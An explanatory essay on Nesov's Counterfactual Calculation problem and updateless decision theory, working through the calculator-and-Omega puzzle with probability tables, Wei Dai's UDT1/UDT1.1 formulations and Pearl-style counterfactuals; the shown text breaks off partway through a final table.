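# Updateless Decision Theory and the Counterfactual Calculation Problem: Should You Act on What You Saw?

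## What is the Counterfactual Calculation problem?

Counterfactual Calculation is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know all the facts. Vladimir Nesov, who took part in the online discussions that shaped updateless decision theory (UDT), posed it in January 2011. UDT, which Wei Dai first set out in 2009, holds that an agent should do what the best policy, judged by the agent's prior, prescribes for its observation (both terms are defined below). In the thought experiment, someone has read a fairly reliable calculator and is 99% sure that a certain number is even. They must decide what answer they would like on the test sheet in the worlds where the calculator showed "odd". Under UDT, they should choose "odd".

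That sounds like a mistake, and several of the first readers thought it was one. Many of the post's 188 comments are about what the problem is rather than how to solve it. Small changes in the set-up change the answer, so the details matter.

### The set-up

An agent is taking a test, and one question on it asks whether Q is even. Q is a complicated formula that works out to some whole number. The agent cannot work it out unaided, and nothing about the formula favours one parity over the other, so the agent starts out at 50/50. From there:

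1. The agent types Q into an old calculator, which displays the parity of the result. The calculator is right 99% of the time, and its errors are random. No formula trips it up systematically; on any formula at all it has a 1% chance of slipping. (The randomness may even be quantum randomness, if that helps anyone to picture it.)
2. The display reads "even". The agent is now 99% sure that Q is Even, and writes "even" on the test sheet. Capitals here stand for the true parity of Q, and lower case in quotation marks for what a display shows or what someone writes down.
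3. Omega appears. Omega is a stock figure in puzzles of this kind, an imagined being that is trustworthy and predicts the agent's choices without error. It asks the agent to consider the worlds in which, on this same occasion and with this same formula, the calculator showed "odd". Those worlds contain a test sheet too. What should Omega write on it?

The agent's only decision is whether to answer "even" or "odd". The sheet in front of the agent, where the calculator showed "even", is its *own sheet*. The one where the calculator showed "odd" is the *other sheet*. For now, we assume the agent wants a correct answer on both sheets.

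### Nesov's clarifications

Nesov amended the post and answered questions under it for some time, mostly to close off readings he had not intended.

Q is the same formula in the actual and counterfactual situations, and the agent types the same thing into the calculator in both. One reader compared this to two great physicists having worked out the parity of Q long ago and sealed the answer in a safe. Nothing the calculator shows or anyone writes on a sheet changes that answer. So if Q is Even, it is also Even in the counterfactual where the display reads "odd", and the calculator there has made an error.

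In Nesov's version, an "odd" display comes about in the same way as an "even" one. Somebody types in the formula, and the calculator computes a result, which is right 99 times in 100. The two cases differ only in what the display shows and what follows from that. Omega does not tamper with the calculator. Some readers imagined it changing the digits on the display or repairing a fault in the circuit, but either would make a different problem.

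The agent who saw "odd" has no say. This person exists in the story, is taking the same test, and would presumably write "odd" if left alone. Nesov sets this person's choice aside: Omega's entry is the final answer on the other sheet. One reader would have preferred to hand the decision back to the person who saw "odd", which is a sensible wish, but the problem does not offer that option. Nor does anything run in the opposite direction. The agent who saw "even" keeps control of its own sheet, and nobody on the "odd" side sends instructions back. (A different reader had assumed that each side controlled the other's sheet. Nesov called this an elegant variant and said it was not what he had asked.)

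Omega writes whatever answer the agent commands, even if it is wrong. A couple of commenters had assumed that Omega would fill in the correct answer, but then the agent would have nothing to decide.

The phrase "the world where the calculator showed 'odd'" describes many worlds, although it sounds like it means only this world with one detail changed. In some of them Q is Odd and the calculator worked properly, and in others Q is Even and the calculator made an error. Nesov calls what the phrase describes an *event*, which in probability theory means a set of possible worlds that share some property, such as all the worlds in which the display reads "odd". The agent's command applies to every world in the event. The agent cannot ask for "odd" in the worlds where that is correct and "even" in the rest, because it would need to know the parity of Q to tell them apart, and then it would not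 need the calculator.

### Omega's two jobs

It is easy to lose track of what Omega does, because it does two quite different things in two different places.

On the "even" side it asks a question, and that is all. Nesov remarked that a janitor could do this part just as well. The agent has to believe the description of the arrangement, so whoever asks must be trustworthy, but no special powers come into it. The visit is also no surprise, given the display: Omega always turns up on the "even" side to ask. (Other rules for when it turns up are possible, and some of them change the answer.)

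When the display reads "odd", nobody asks the agent anything. The agent types in Q, sees "odd", and writes "odd" on the sheet. Omega then has to enter what the agent who saw "even" would command. No such agent exists in this world, so Omega predicts what this same person would have said if the display had read "even" and someone had asked the question. If the prediction is "even", Omega replaces the answer on the sheet with "even"; otherwise the sheet still reads "odd".

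The two worlds are connected because the same agent, with the same way of making decisions, is in both, and Omega can tell in either world how the agent decides. No message passes between them. One commenter objected that asking the agent to imagine a different world changes nothing, and that Omega might as well be revising its own fantasies. The objection would be fair if Omega only asked the agent to imagine that world. But Omega also writes on the sheet in every world where the display reads "odd", and what it writes depends on whether the agent would say "even" or "odd".

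### The probabilities

The 50/50 that the agent starts with is its *prior*, meaning the probability of a claim before an observation. There are two things to be uncertain about, the parity of Q and the reading on the display, and so there are four combinations. The probability that two things hold together is their *joint probability*. For Q being Even and the display reading "even", it is the prior probability of Even times the chance that the calculator gets an Even formula right:

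0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495

The probability that Q is even and the display reads "odd" is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The calculation for an odd Q is the same with the parities exchanged.

| | Display reads "even" | Display reads "odd" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Q is Even** | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| **Q is Odd** | 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In 10,000 tests, each with a different formula, about 5,000 of the formulas would be Even and 5,000 Odd. The calculator would show "even" for 4,950 of the Even formulas and, wrongly, for 50 of the Odd ones. It would show "odd" for the other 4,950 Odd formulas and, wrongly, for the other 50 Even ones.

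Now the agent looks at the display and sees "even". That rules out the right-hand column of readings and leaves two cells, 0.495 and 0.005, which together make 0.5. The share of Even within that column is

0.495 / (0.495 + 0.005) = 0.99

This is the *posterior*, the probability of the claim after taking the observation into account, and it is where the agent's 99% comes from. *Updating* means using the posterior instead of the prior in all later decisions. This is so plainly right for nearly every purpose that people do it without noticing.

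Omega's question is about the "odd" display column, which mirrors the "even" column. "Odd" displays have a total probability of 0.5, of which 0.495 is for cases where Q is Odd. Both sides of the dispute accept all four numbers in the table, but they disagree about which numbers the agent may still use after seeing "even".

A commenter objected to counting both rows of the table. Q is a formula, so it is either Even in every possible world or Odd in every possible world, and one of the rows therefore describes worlds that could not exist. Nesov replied that an agent that does not know which row is impossible has to consider both, and that this is a standard tool. He pointed out that people do much the same when they make decisions. Only one of the actions a person weighs will happen, and the others are in that sense impossible, but nobody can choose without thinking them through. The agent's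 condition is usually called *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about a mathematical fact that is already settled but that the agent has not worked out. The 0.5 in each row measures the agent's ignorance and does not imply that arithmetic differs between worlds.

A *policy* is a complete rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. In an ordinary test with this calculator there are two possible observations, and "write whatever the display shows" is a policy, as is "write 'even' regardless". In Nesov's problem the choice of the person who sees "odd" has no effect on any sheet, so the part of a policy that matters is what the agent does on seeing "even". That part has two entries, one for each sheet:

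- "even" on its own sheet, "even" on the other sheet
- "even" on its own sheet, "odd" on the other sheet
- "odd" on its own sheet, "even" on the other sheet
- "odd" on its own sheet, "odd" on the other sheet

The last two policies are hard to defend, because the answer they put on the agent's own sheet is wrong 99 times in 100, and nobody in the dispute recommends them. After seeing "even", an agent that follows UDT writes "even" on its own sheet, like everybody else. Despite the theory's name, the agent may act on what it sees whenever the best policy requires it, which is often. But it still compares policies using the prior, not the posterior. The dispute is therefore between the first policy and the second, and UDT favours the second because that policy gets more of the sheets right when the agent scores it by the prior.

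### What the post was for

Nesov thought the updateless answer was easy to compute, and his post dealt with the updateless view in a parenthesis. On that view, what one learns from the calculator is "not knowledge", or is knowledge only in the sense that one should bet a certain way. He then said that this does not address the interesting part. After looking at the display, the agent has a strong sense that the result has become *known*. Nesov wanted to understand why that sense works perfectly well on the agent's own sheet but, if the updateless answer is correct, misleads it on the other one.

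One commenter asked whether anything would change if the test used a coin shaken in a sealed box and a scanner instead of a calculator. The probabilities can be made identical, and a coin would be easier to think about because people readily imagine it landing the other way up. Nesov replied that he had chosen a mathematical statement in order to compare two kinds of knowledge. *Observational knowledge* comes from looking at something, such as a calculator display, and *logical knowledge* comes from reasoning or proof. A coin would not show this contrast, since few people expect to learn about coins by proof. People ordinarily take logical knowledge to hold everywhere, so someone who has proved that Q is Even would expect to rely on the proof when thinking about any world, including one with a faulty calculator. The display concerns the same statement and leaves the agent nearly as confident,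 but on the updateless answer the agent should rely on it only in worlds where the display reads "even".

Nesov ends the post with questions that follow from this, and he leaves them open. Why does observational knowledge work in one's own possible worlds but not in counterfactual ones? How much of what passes for logical knowledge is really like the calculator reading, and might it also fail to apply in some counterfactuals? People still dispute whether the reading counts as knowledge at all.

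The agent, meanwhile, has to tell Omega something, and there are two candidates.

Q has the same parity in every world, and the agent is 99% sure that it is even. Wherever the calculator showed "odd", it was most likely wrong, so the other sheet should read "even".

The argument for writing "odd" is that the command applies in every world where the display reads "odd". By the agent's prior, Q is Odd in 99% of those worlds, so the other sheet should read "odd".

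## How does updateless decision theory arrive at "odd"?

The argument for "odd" uses the agent's prior even though the agent has already seen the display. The justification comes from how Wei Dai built UDT. He treated a decision as the output of a computer program, and in his construction the agent never replaces its prior with its posterior.

### The agent as a program

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, his post of 2009, Dai asks the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm is a program with source code S. It receives an input X, a string of bits that holds all its memories and everything its senses have delivered, and it has to return an output Y. Choosing Y is the decision. (It is no help to answer "run S and see", because Dai is trying to work out what S should be.)

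If S returns Y on input X instead of some other output Z, any larger program that runs S on X will receive Y, and the rest of its run may go differently as a result. Dai calls these effects the computational consequences of the choice. He also considers programs that contain S′, which was written separately but always returns the same output as S when given the same input. S and S′ agree as a matter of logic, without any signal passing between them. Dai calls this wider class of effects logical consequences, which are why Omega's predictions matter to the agent. Omega can predict the agent's choice without a copy of its code by using any computation whose result always matches that choice.

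Dai treats the physical universe as also being a program, with S inside it. The literature calls this a *world program*. An agent may not know which program describes its universe, so it works with a list of them, P₁, P₂ and so on. An *execution history* is a complete record of what a program does when it runs. A utility function represents the agent's preferences by giving a numerical score to each combination of histories, one history per program.

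To choose well, the agent needs to know which histories would follow from each output, but it usually cannot work that out in full. Dai therefore uses a subroutine he calls the "mathematical intuition". For each output Y, it gives a probability for every combination of histories, supposing that S returns Y on input X. Dai does not explain how it would work. Nobody had a good theory of logical uncertainty at the time, and he says he is assuming the problem away for now. For each output, S then multiplies each probability by the utility of the corresponding histories and adds up the products. It returns the output with the highest total.

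Dai illustrated this with short programs in Python, among them one for counterfactual mugging, a related puzzle in which Omega asks for $100 after a coin toss. The calculator problem goes into the same style easily:

```
def P(calculator):
    truth = parity_of(Q)
    if calculator == "works":
        display = truth
    else:
        display = opposite(truth)

    if display == "even":
        sheet = S("even").own_sheet
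    else:
        sheet = Omega_Predict(S, "even").other_sheet

    return 1 if sheet == truth else 0
```

Here S("even") returns two words, the answer for the agent's own sheet and the command for the other sheet. The program returns 1 if the sheet ends up with the right answer and 0 otherwise. S("odd") does not appear because Omega's entry is final on the "odd" side. S("even") matters in both branches. When the display reads "even", the program runs S directly. When it reads "odd", the program runs Omega's predictor, whose result depends on what S would return on "even".

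### Why there is no update

In Dai's procedure, the input X specifies which output the agent is choosing. The agent compares "S returns Y on X" with "S returns Z on X". It never eliminates the worlds in which it would have received a different input, or scales up the probabilities of the rest.

Dai argues that an agent that doesn't update will usually still act as if it had updated. This matters because an agent that ignored its observations would do badly at almost everything. Suppose a world program never runs S on input X, and nothing in it depends logically on what S returns for X. Then the program contributes the same amount to the total whichever output the agent picks, so the agent can leave it out of the comparison without setting its probability to zero.

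Dai's example is an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent gives a probability that the ball will be red, and it scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. The best prediction under this score is the true frequency, so the agent should give 0.5 before the first draw. If the first ball is red, four of the remaining nine are red, so the agent should then give 4/9, or about 0.444. Dai's printout of a sample run shows this value.

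An updateless agent chooses the function from past draws to predictions that scores best across all 10! (about 3.6 million) orders in which the balls could come out. Its prediction after "red" affects the score only in orders that begin with a red ball. The next ball is also red in 4/9 of those, so the agent predicts 4/9. The other orders stay in the calculation, but they add the same amount to the score whatever the agent predicts after "red", so they don't affect its choice.

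The agent's own sheet works like the urn. Its answer there affects only worlds in which the display reads "even", so the agent writes the same answer as one that updates.

The command for the other sheet affects only worlds in which the display reads "odd", all of which the agent's observation has ruled out. In the urn example, the agent's choice could not affect the ruled-out worlds, so they canceled. Here they do not cancel, because the score in them depends on the command. The agent can still judge the command because it never set the probabilities of these worlds to zero.

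Arguing with a commenter under his post, Nesov said that being updateless means not forgetting about the counterfactuals and using prior probabilities everywhere. He took the relevant quantity to be the probability that Q is Odd and the display reads "odd". Conditioning that probability on the display reading "even" made no sense to him. Taken literally, the conditional probability is zero, since the display cannot read both. An agent that conditioned everything on its own display would therefore give no weight to the other sheet and would have no reason to prefer one command to the other.

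### The 2010 revision

In the 2009 version, which Dai now calls UDT1, the agent receives an input and looks for the best output for that input. But when he described solutions to particular problems, he often spoke of finding the best function from inputs to outputs, then returning its output for the given input. He had assumed that the two methods were equivalent because the theory already accounted for logical connections between different runs of the same agent. In February 2010 he published an example that seemed to show they were not equivalent.

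Two identical copies of an agent receive different inputs, 1 and 2. Each has to return A or B, and they cannot communicate. Each gets $10 if they return different letters and nothing otherwise.

The copy with input 1 has no more reason to favour A than B. It may reason that the other copy runs the same code and will make the same choice, but then it seems to get nothing whichever letter it picks. If it breaks the tie alphabetically, so does the other copy, and both return A.

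Dai's revision, UDT1.1, has the agent choose a complete map from inputs to outputs before using its input. There are four such maps here, and two of them pay: "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2". The copies search through the maps in the same way, so they choose the same one. Each copy then looks at its own number. If they chose "A on 1, B on 2", the copy with input 1 returns A, the copy with input 2 returns B, and they collect $10 each.

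UDT1 would be stuck even without the tie between the two good maps. One commenter gave a variant in which both copies prefer "A on 1, B on 2" to the reverse, so there is a single best map. The copy with input 1 still cannot tell what returning A would lead to unless it knows what happens on input 2.

Tyrrell McAllister, another participant in these discussions, was not convinced that the example defeats UDT1. He pointed out that an unmodified UDT1 agent would get the money if its mathematical intuition were certain, on input 1, that A leads to $10 each and B to nothing, and, on input 2, of the opposite. A critic called this cheating, since McAllister had picked the winning strategy himself and stored it in the intuition. McAllister replied that neither he nor Dai had claimed to explain where the intuition comes from, and that he was only showing that a successful UDT1 agent exists. He is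 right that one exists, but it succeeds only if somebody has supplied it with a convenient intuition, whereas a UDT1.1 agent can find the good map by searching.

The wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* on LessWrong, the forum where most of this discussion took place, gives an example in which the agent fails for a slightly different reason. Someone flips a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers a choice of $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have said if the coin had landed the other way, and they pay nothing if the two answers differ. Suppose the agent starts out 90% sure that its counterpart says "$10". Choosing $10 is then worth 0.9 × $10 = $9 on average, and choosing $20 is worth 0.1 × $20 = $2, so a UDT1 agent takes the $10. A UDT1.1 agent compares whole maps from coin result to answer, and it takes the $20 because "$20 either way" pays $20 for certain.

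In Nesov's problem the two versions agree, because only the agent's output on input "even" can end up on either sheet, so there is no other output to coordinate it with. UDT1.1 is still more convenient, since its maps are the policies in the calculator problem.

### The formula

McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out both versions in standard notation. For UDT1.1, the expected utility of a policy is

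EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E), summed over every E in **E**

with these symbols:

- f is a policy, written as a function from inputs to outputs.
- E is a sequence ⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩ with one possible execution history for each world program P₁, P₂, ….
- **E** is the set of all such sequences.
- M is the mathematical intuition. M(f, E) is the probability that every program Pᵢ has the history Eᵢ if the agent implements f. For any given f, these probabilities add up to 1.
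- U(E) is the utility of the sequence E, a real number.

The agent computes EU(f) for every policy f it might be implementing and picks the policy f\* with the highest value. When it receives an input X, it returns f\*(X).

X does not appear in the formula. As McAllister notes, the agent can do the whole calculation before it has any input. If it remembers f\*, it never has to calculate expected utility again and only looks up an answer. Someone in the discussion under *Towards a New Decision Theory* had already suggested much the same procedure, in which the agent imagines that its creator, with unlimited time, had filled in a giant table with the best output for every possible input, and then returns the entry for X.

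### Applying it to the calculator

Let U be 1 if the sheet ends up with the right answer and 0 if it ends up with the wrong one. Each combination of true parity and display keeps the probability it had before the agent looked. The agent writes "even" on its own sheet, and the two commands for the other sheet then compare like this:

| Parity and display | Probability | Score if the command is "even" | Score if the command is "odd" |
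|---|---|---|---|
| Even, "even" | 0.495 | 1 | 1 |
| Odd, "even" | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Even, "odd" | 0.005 | 1 | 0 |
| Odd, "odd" | 0.495 | 0 | 1 |
| **Expected utility** | | **0.50** | **0.99** |

For the command "even", the sum is 0.495 + 0.005 = 0.50. For "odd", it is 0.495 + 0.495 = 0.99. The agent's own sheet contributes 0.495 to both sums, so the difference comes entirely from the other sheet, which contributes 0.005 for "even" and 0.495 for "odd".

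The policy of "odd" on both sheets scores 0.005 + 0.495 = 0.50, and the policy of "odd" on the agent's own sheet and "even" on the other scores 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.01.

An agent that commands "even" ends up with "even" on the sheet whatever the display shows. That answer is right if Q is Even, which has a prior probability of one half, so the agent would do equally well without the calculator. Over 10,000 tests with different formulas, this agent would get about 5,000 sheets right, and an agent that commands "odd" would get about 9,900.

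### When the command should be "even"

UDT does not always favour "odd". Let p be the prior probability that Q is Even, and let r be the reliability of the calculator, the chance that it shows the true parity (the same for Even and Odd formulas). There are two ways for the display to read "odd":

- Q is Even and the calculator slipped, with probability p(1 − r).
- Q is Odd and the calculator worked, with probability (1 − p)r.

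The command "even" is right on the other sheet if Q is Even, and "odd" is right if Q is Odd. So "odd" is the better command exactly when

(1 − p)r > p(1 − r)

Multiplying out gives r − pr > p − pr. The term pr cancels, which leaves

r > p

Writing "even" on the agent's own sheet contributes pr to the expected utility. With that included, the command "even" has an expected utility of pr + p(1 − r) = p, and the command "odd" has pr + (1 − p)r = r. Here p is how often the agent would be right by always writing "even", and r is how often it would be right by copying the display. In Nesov's problem, p is 0.5 and r is 0.99, so "odd" has a much higher expected utility.

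("Even" is the right answer for the agent's own sheet as long as p + r is greater than 1. If the agent had started out nearly certain that Q was Odd, it should write "odd" there even though the display reads "even".)

Now suppose the agent knows something about Q in advance, such as that the formula comes from a family in which 995 members out of 1,000 are Even. Then p = 0.995, and with the same calculator p exceeds r. The command should be "even", which scores 0.995 against 0.99. Out of 100,000 formulas from this family, about 99,500 are Even, and the calculator wrongly shows "odd" for 995 of them. About 500 are Odd, and it correctly shows "odd" for 495 of those. About two thirds of the 1,490 "odd" displays are therefore errors, because an Odd formula is even less likely than a calculator error.

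Someone who saw "odd" in that situation and updated on it in the ordinary way would also write "even". In Nesov's version, such a person would write "odd", which again matches UDT's command. For any p and r, UDT favours commanding the answer that someone with the same prior should give after actually seeing "odd".

A few cases side by side show how little the agent's final confidence settles:

| Prior p | Reliability r | Confidence in Even after seeing "even" | Utility of "even" | Utility of "odd" | Better command |
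|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | "odd" |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 99.9% | 0.90 | 0.99 | "odd" |
| 0.995 | 0.99 | 99.995% | 0.995 | 0.99 | "even" |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 99% | 0.99 | 0.50 | "even" |

A calculator with r = 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, so an agent that uses one and ends up 99% sure that the answer is even must have been 99% sure from the start. An agent with p = 0.5 and a good calculator is also 99% sure of this after seeing "even". The two agents should still give Omega opposite commands, because their confidence comes from different sources. The first agent's prior applies whatever the display shows, but the second agent relies on a reading of "even", which doesn't occur in any world where the other sheet exists.

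### Where to put the probabilities

The table of scores treats the four combinations of parity and display as four possibilities. UDT can represent this uncertainty in two places, and McAllister and Nesov favoured different ones.

In McAllister's notation, one world program can have several possible histories, as far as the agent knows, and the mathematical intuition M assigns probabilities to them. He analyzed Dai's game with the two copies using a single world program with four histories. The calculator problem can be treated the same way, as one program with four histories to which M assigns 0.495, 0.005, 0.005 and 0.495. A random slip in the circuit and the agent's ignorance of arithmetic then both count as uncertainty about how the program will run.

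Nesov accepted McAllister's notation as an accurate account of Dai's original theory, but pointed out that incomplete knowledge of a program can instead be represented in the list of programs. Each alternative becomes a separate, completely described program, which is closer to what people usually mean by possible worlds. For the calculator, this gives two programs, P("works") and P("slips"). The agent cares about them in the proportion 0.99 to 0.01, and those weights go into the utility function. M then covers only the parity of Q, so only the 0.5 counts as a logical probability. Because Q is the same formula in both programs, M assigns 0.5 to Q being Even in both, 0.5 to Q being Odd in both, and 0 to the combinations where the parities differ.

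The command "odd" now gets the sheet right in P("works") whatever the parity of Q, and wrong in P("slips") whatever the parity:

0.99 × (0.5 + 0.5) + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

The command "even" is right in both programs if Q is Even, and wrong in both if it is Odd:

0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.50

These are the same totals as before. Each combination of parity and calculator behaviour contributes a probability for one times a weight for the other, and 0.5 × 0.99 is 0.495 whichever factor goes into M. This equivalence would not hold for every kind of preference. Dai allows utility functions that score a combination of histories as a whole, and an agent that cared only about getting the sheet right in both programs at once would need the longer list to express that preference. The agent in Nesov's problem just wants right answers, so the scores add up and it can do the calculation either way.

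### How much the theory settles

In 2009, while the theory was still taking shape, Nesov was unenthusiastic about the idea of choosing a whole strategy. He said that it achieves reflective consistency more or less by definition. An agent is reflectively consistent if it would not want to replace its way of making decisions with another, and an agent that already follows the strategy it judges best has nothing better to switch to. But he thought this left largely open what the agent should prefer and how it should choose the strategy.

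The calculator problem supports his point. Picking the larger of 0.50 and 0.99 takes no theory. Those values come from M and U, which the agent had before it began. Together they supplied a prior of 0.5, a reliability of 0.99, and an equal interest in both sheets. The 0.5 assumes that M is too weak to work out Q. If M could do the arithmetic, the agent would start with p at 1 or 0 and would command the true parity.

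Someone who favours "even" can therefore accept the formula and dispute its inputs. Replacing the prior of 0.5 with the posterior of 0.99, because the agent has seen the display, makes the two commands tie. With p = 0.99 and r = 0.99, the "even" and "odd" readings come from equally reliable calculators and cancel out, leaving the agent at 50/50. To favour "even", the agent has to apply its 99% confidence in "even" to the other sheet and also give no weight to the "odd" reading there.

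## Why does "even" seem right, and what does "if it had shown odd" mean?

People who favour "even" give the "odd" reading no weight because nobody has seen it. The "even" on the agent's own display is evidence about arithmetic, but a display that Omega only asks the agent to imagine is not. One reader of Nesov's post found the problem easy on these grounds, answered "even", and asked what they were missing.

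### The argument for "even"

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Q has one parity. No display can change it, so it is the same in every world where the agent types Q in.
2. Having seen "even", the agent is 99% sure that Q is Even.
3. The agent is therefore 99% sure that "even" is the right answer on any sheet that asks about Q, including a sheet in a world where the display read "odd". (The calculator in that world has probably slipped.)
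4. Omega will write whatever the agent commands, and the agent wants the right answer there.
5. So the agent should command "even".

Someone challenged the remark about the slip, asking what evidence the agent could have that a 99% reliable calculator was wrong. The reply was that the calculator in front of the agent was very probably right, so one showing the opposite for the same formula was very probably wrong.

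People reason this way all the time without harm. Suppose your only source for the capital of Australia is an encyclopedia, which says it is Canberra. You can confidently say that if the entry had said Sydney, it would have been a misprint, even though you would have believed it. And if someone offered to correct the copies that say Sydney, you would tell them to put Canberra.

The agent can likewise concede that the person who saw "odd" would reasonably think Q was Odd. But the agent wants the sheet to be correct, whatever that person would believe. Another commenter said the question is what you want on that sheet given what you know your own calculator shows, and that nothing obliges you to ignore that evidence.

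Answering "odd" sounds almost incoherent, because the agent agrees that Q is the same number everywhere and very probably even, yet asks Omega to write "odd".

### What the phrase can mean

There is also a well-developed theory of "what if" questions that appears to support "even". Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, built it on causal models. A causal model lists some variables and gives a rule for how each one depends on the others. To find out what would have happened if some variable had been different, Pearl takes three steps:

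1. Use the evidence to infer the background facts, meaning whatever the model takes as given.
2. Delete the rule for the variable in the "if" clause and set that variable to the supposed value.
3. Run the altered model forward from the background facts inferred in step 1, and read off the result.

*Counterfactuals* (Rosen, 2017), a set of slides for a machine learning reading group, works through one of Pearl's examples using cats. Someone opens the door whenever the temperature is above 20°C. Two cats, Oscar and Bastet, go out when the door opens, and the birds leave the feeder if either cat is outside. The birds have left. Would they have left if Bastet had stayed in? We infer from the empty feeder that the day is warm. We then delete the rule that sends Bastet out and keep her indoors. The day is still warm, so Oscar still goes out and the birds still leave.

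In the calculator problem, the background facts are the parity of Q and whether the calculator slipped. The reading "even" leaves two possibilities: Q is Even and the calculator worked (0.99), or Q is Odd and it slipped (0.01). Setting the display to "odd" cuts the link from Q to the display and leaves everything before the display as it was, so Q is still Even with probability 0.99. Rosen quotes a general rule from Pearl and his co-author Alexander Balke that a variable keeps the distribution it had if it does not causally depend on the one you changed. The rule applies here because the parity of a formula doesn't depend on what a calculator displays.

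The agent could also cut the link and set aside the "even" reading. It then has no information about Q, so the probability of Even returns to 0.5. If it leaves the link alone and sets aside the "even" reading, it is judging Nesov's event by the prior. "Odd" displays come mostly from Odd formulas under the prior, so the probability of Even is 0.01. If it leaves the link alone and keeps the "even" reading, it has two readings from equally reliable calculators, one "even" and one "odd". These cancel, so the probability of Even is again 0.5.

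| Probability that Q is Even "if the display had shown 'odd'" | Link from Q to the display intact | Link cut |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent keeps what it learned from "even"** | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| **Agent sets it aside** | 0.01 | 0.5 |

English speakers move between these readings without noticing. Balke and Pearl give an example of two people doing this in conversation. In Rosen's version, they are watching two cats, Bastet and Oscar. Bastet usually goes out if there is a crow in the yard and almost never otherwise. Oscar is afraid of the crow and usually goes out only if it is absent. The two people see Bastet indoors and conclude that the crow is probably absent and Oscar is outside. "If Bastet were outside," says the first, "she and Oscar would surely chase each other." The second disagrees: if Bastet were outside, the crow would be too, and Oscar would have stayed in.

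Both observers have a point, because the first was talking about moving Bastet and the second was talking about seeing her somewhere else. In the slides, the crow turns up with probability 0.6, and seeing Bastet indoors raises the probability that it is absent from 0.4 to about 0.87. If we then pick Bastet up and put her outside, the probability that the crow is absent stays at 0.87, and Oscar is outside with probability 0.84. If we had instead looked out and seen Bastet there, the same model would give a probability of only about 0.02 that the crow is absent and about 0.12 that Oscar is outside.

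Balke and Pearl side with the first observer. They hold that a sentence about what *would* happen should leave the past as it was, including anything we have inferred from real observations. By that standard, if the display had shown "odd", Q would still probably be Even. This seems a fair reading of the English phrase. It also suits Pearl's uses of counterfactuals. For instance, Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, uses them to compute the probability that one event was a sufficient cause of another. To find out whether a match caused a particular fire, we should use everything we know about that fire.

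Two commenters under Nesov's post ran into the same ambiguity. cousin_it suspected that the question was confusing because it mixed several counterfactual worlds, and asked exactly where the counterfactual world diverges from the actual one. cousin_it answered "even" if Omega only changes the display, and "odd" if Omega repairs an error inside the calculator. Both answers are right for their cases, though the second case assumes that there was an error to repair. lukstafi first treated the "odd" display as a made-up observation that was still linked to Q, which leads to "odd", but later switched to setting the display and cutting its link to Q. That leads to "even" if the agent keeps its evidence, and makes the two answers equally likely if it doesn't.

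Nesov answers cousin_it's question by saying that nobody intervenes anywhere. The calculator in the other world works as usual, so the link is intact. This rules out the right-hand column of the table, which contains the only entry that favours "even".

Someone who favours "even" can get round this by changing whether the calculator randomly slipped, instead of changing its display directly. Dehghani, Iliev and Kaufmann, in *Causal Explanations in Counterfactual Reasoning*, argue that it is sometimes unreasonably strict to hold fixed everything that influences whether the "if" clause is true. The calculator is a clear case, because the display can't read "odd" if Q and the circuit's behaviour both stay as they were. The natural thing to change is the random slip, since nobody can change the parity of a formula. If we keep the actual Q and change only whether the slip occurred, the display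 reads "odd" without any tampering, and Q is still Even with probability 0.99.

This version is consistent with everything Nesov said about the calculator. But it matches the actual world with one other world and leaves out how common such worlds are. The display shows "odd" in only 1 in 100 worlds if Q is Even and in 99 in 100 if Q is Odd, and Omega writes on the sheet in all of those "odd" worlds.

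### Is the parity shared?

Two commenters, shokwave and FAWS, argued at length under the post, and for much of that time they seemed to disagree about whether Q could have a different parity in the other world.

Shokwave assumed equal priors and a calculator that is right 99 times in 100, sorted the worlds by the parity of Q and by whether the calculator worked, and reached "odd" much as UDT does. Nesov referred other readers to Shokwave's comment as the straightforward updateless analysis.

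FAWS replied that the analysis would be correct if Q could differ between the actual world and the counterfactual one, but that it could not, so there were only two cases to consider:

- Q is Even in every world. The calculator here is right, and any calculator that shows "odd" is wrong.
- Q is Odd in every world. The calculator here is wrong, and any calculator that shows "odd" is right.

At least one calculator is wrong in each case. FAWS thought that shokwave had combined an Even actual world with an Odd counterfactual, which is impossible.

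Shokwave was not persuaded at first, arguing that the agent is unsure about both the parity and the calculator, so it should still consider every combination. In deterministic physics a coin toss can only come out one way, yet people still consider the case where it comes up tails. Shokwave then brought in the story of the two physicists and their safe, and said explicitly that the answer in the safe was the same in both scenarios. After that, FAWS could no longer see what the disagreement was.

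FAWS was right that the parity is shared, but this doesn't help "even". Suppose that Q has the same parity in every world and that the agent doesn't yet know which. If Q is Even throughout, commanding "even" instead of "odd" corrects the sheet in the 1% of worlds where the display reads "odd". If Q is Odd throughout, the same command spoils the sheet in 99% of worlds. By the prior, the two cases are equally likely:

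- gain from "even" if Q is Even: 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005
- loss from "even" if Q is Odd: 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495

These are the same numbers that UDT gave for the other sheet. Shokwave's analysis doesn't require an Even world and an Odd world to exist side by side. Even and Odd can be rival hypotheses about all the worlds, and each hypothesis still implies how many of those worlds have "odd" displays.

FAWS and shokwave disagreed about how much weight each hypothesis should get. FAWS gave the Even hypothesis 99%, because the agent has seen "even", and shokwave gave it 50%. Nesov said he seemed to agree with all of FAWS's probabilities, but he objected to using them to compute expected utility for the counterfactual. FAWS answered that conditional probabilities are harmless as long as they are the ones that hold wherever the decision is made.

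### Three ways to weigh the commands

For a single formula, imagine 100 worlds that differ only in how the calculator behaves. If the formula is Even, the calculator displays "even" in 99 of them and "odd" in one. If the formula is Odd, these numbers are reversed. The agent doesn't know which set of 100 worlds it is in, and before looking at the display it considers the two sets equally likely.

| | Worlds where the display reads "even" and Omega asks | Worlds where the display reads "odd" and Omega writes |
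|---|---|---|
| **If Q is Even** | 99 | 1 |
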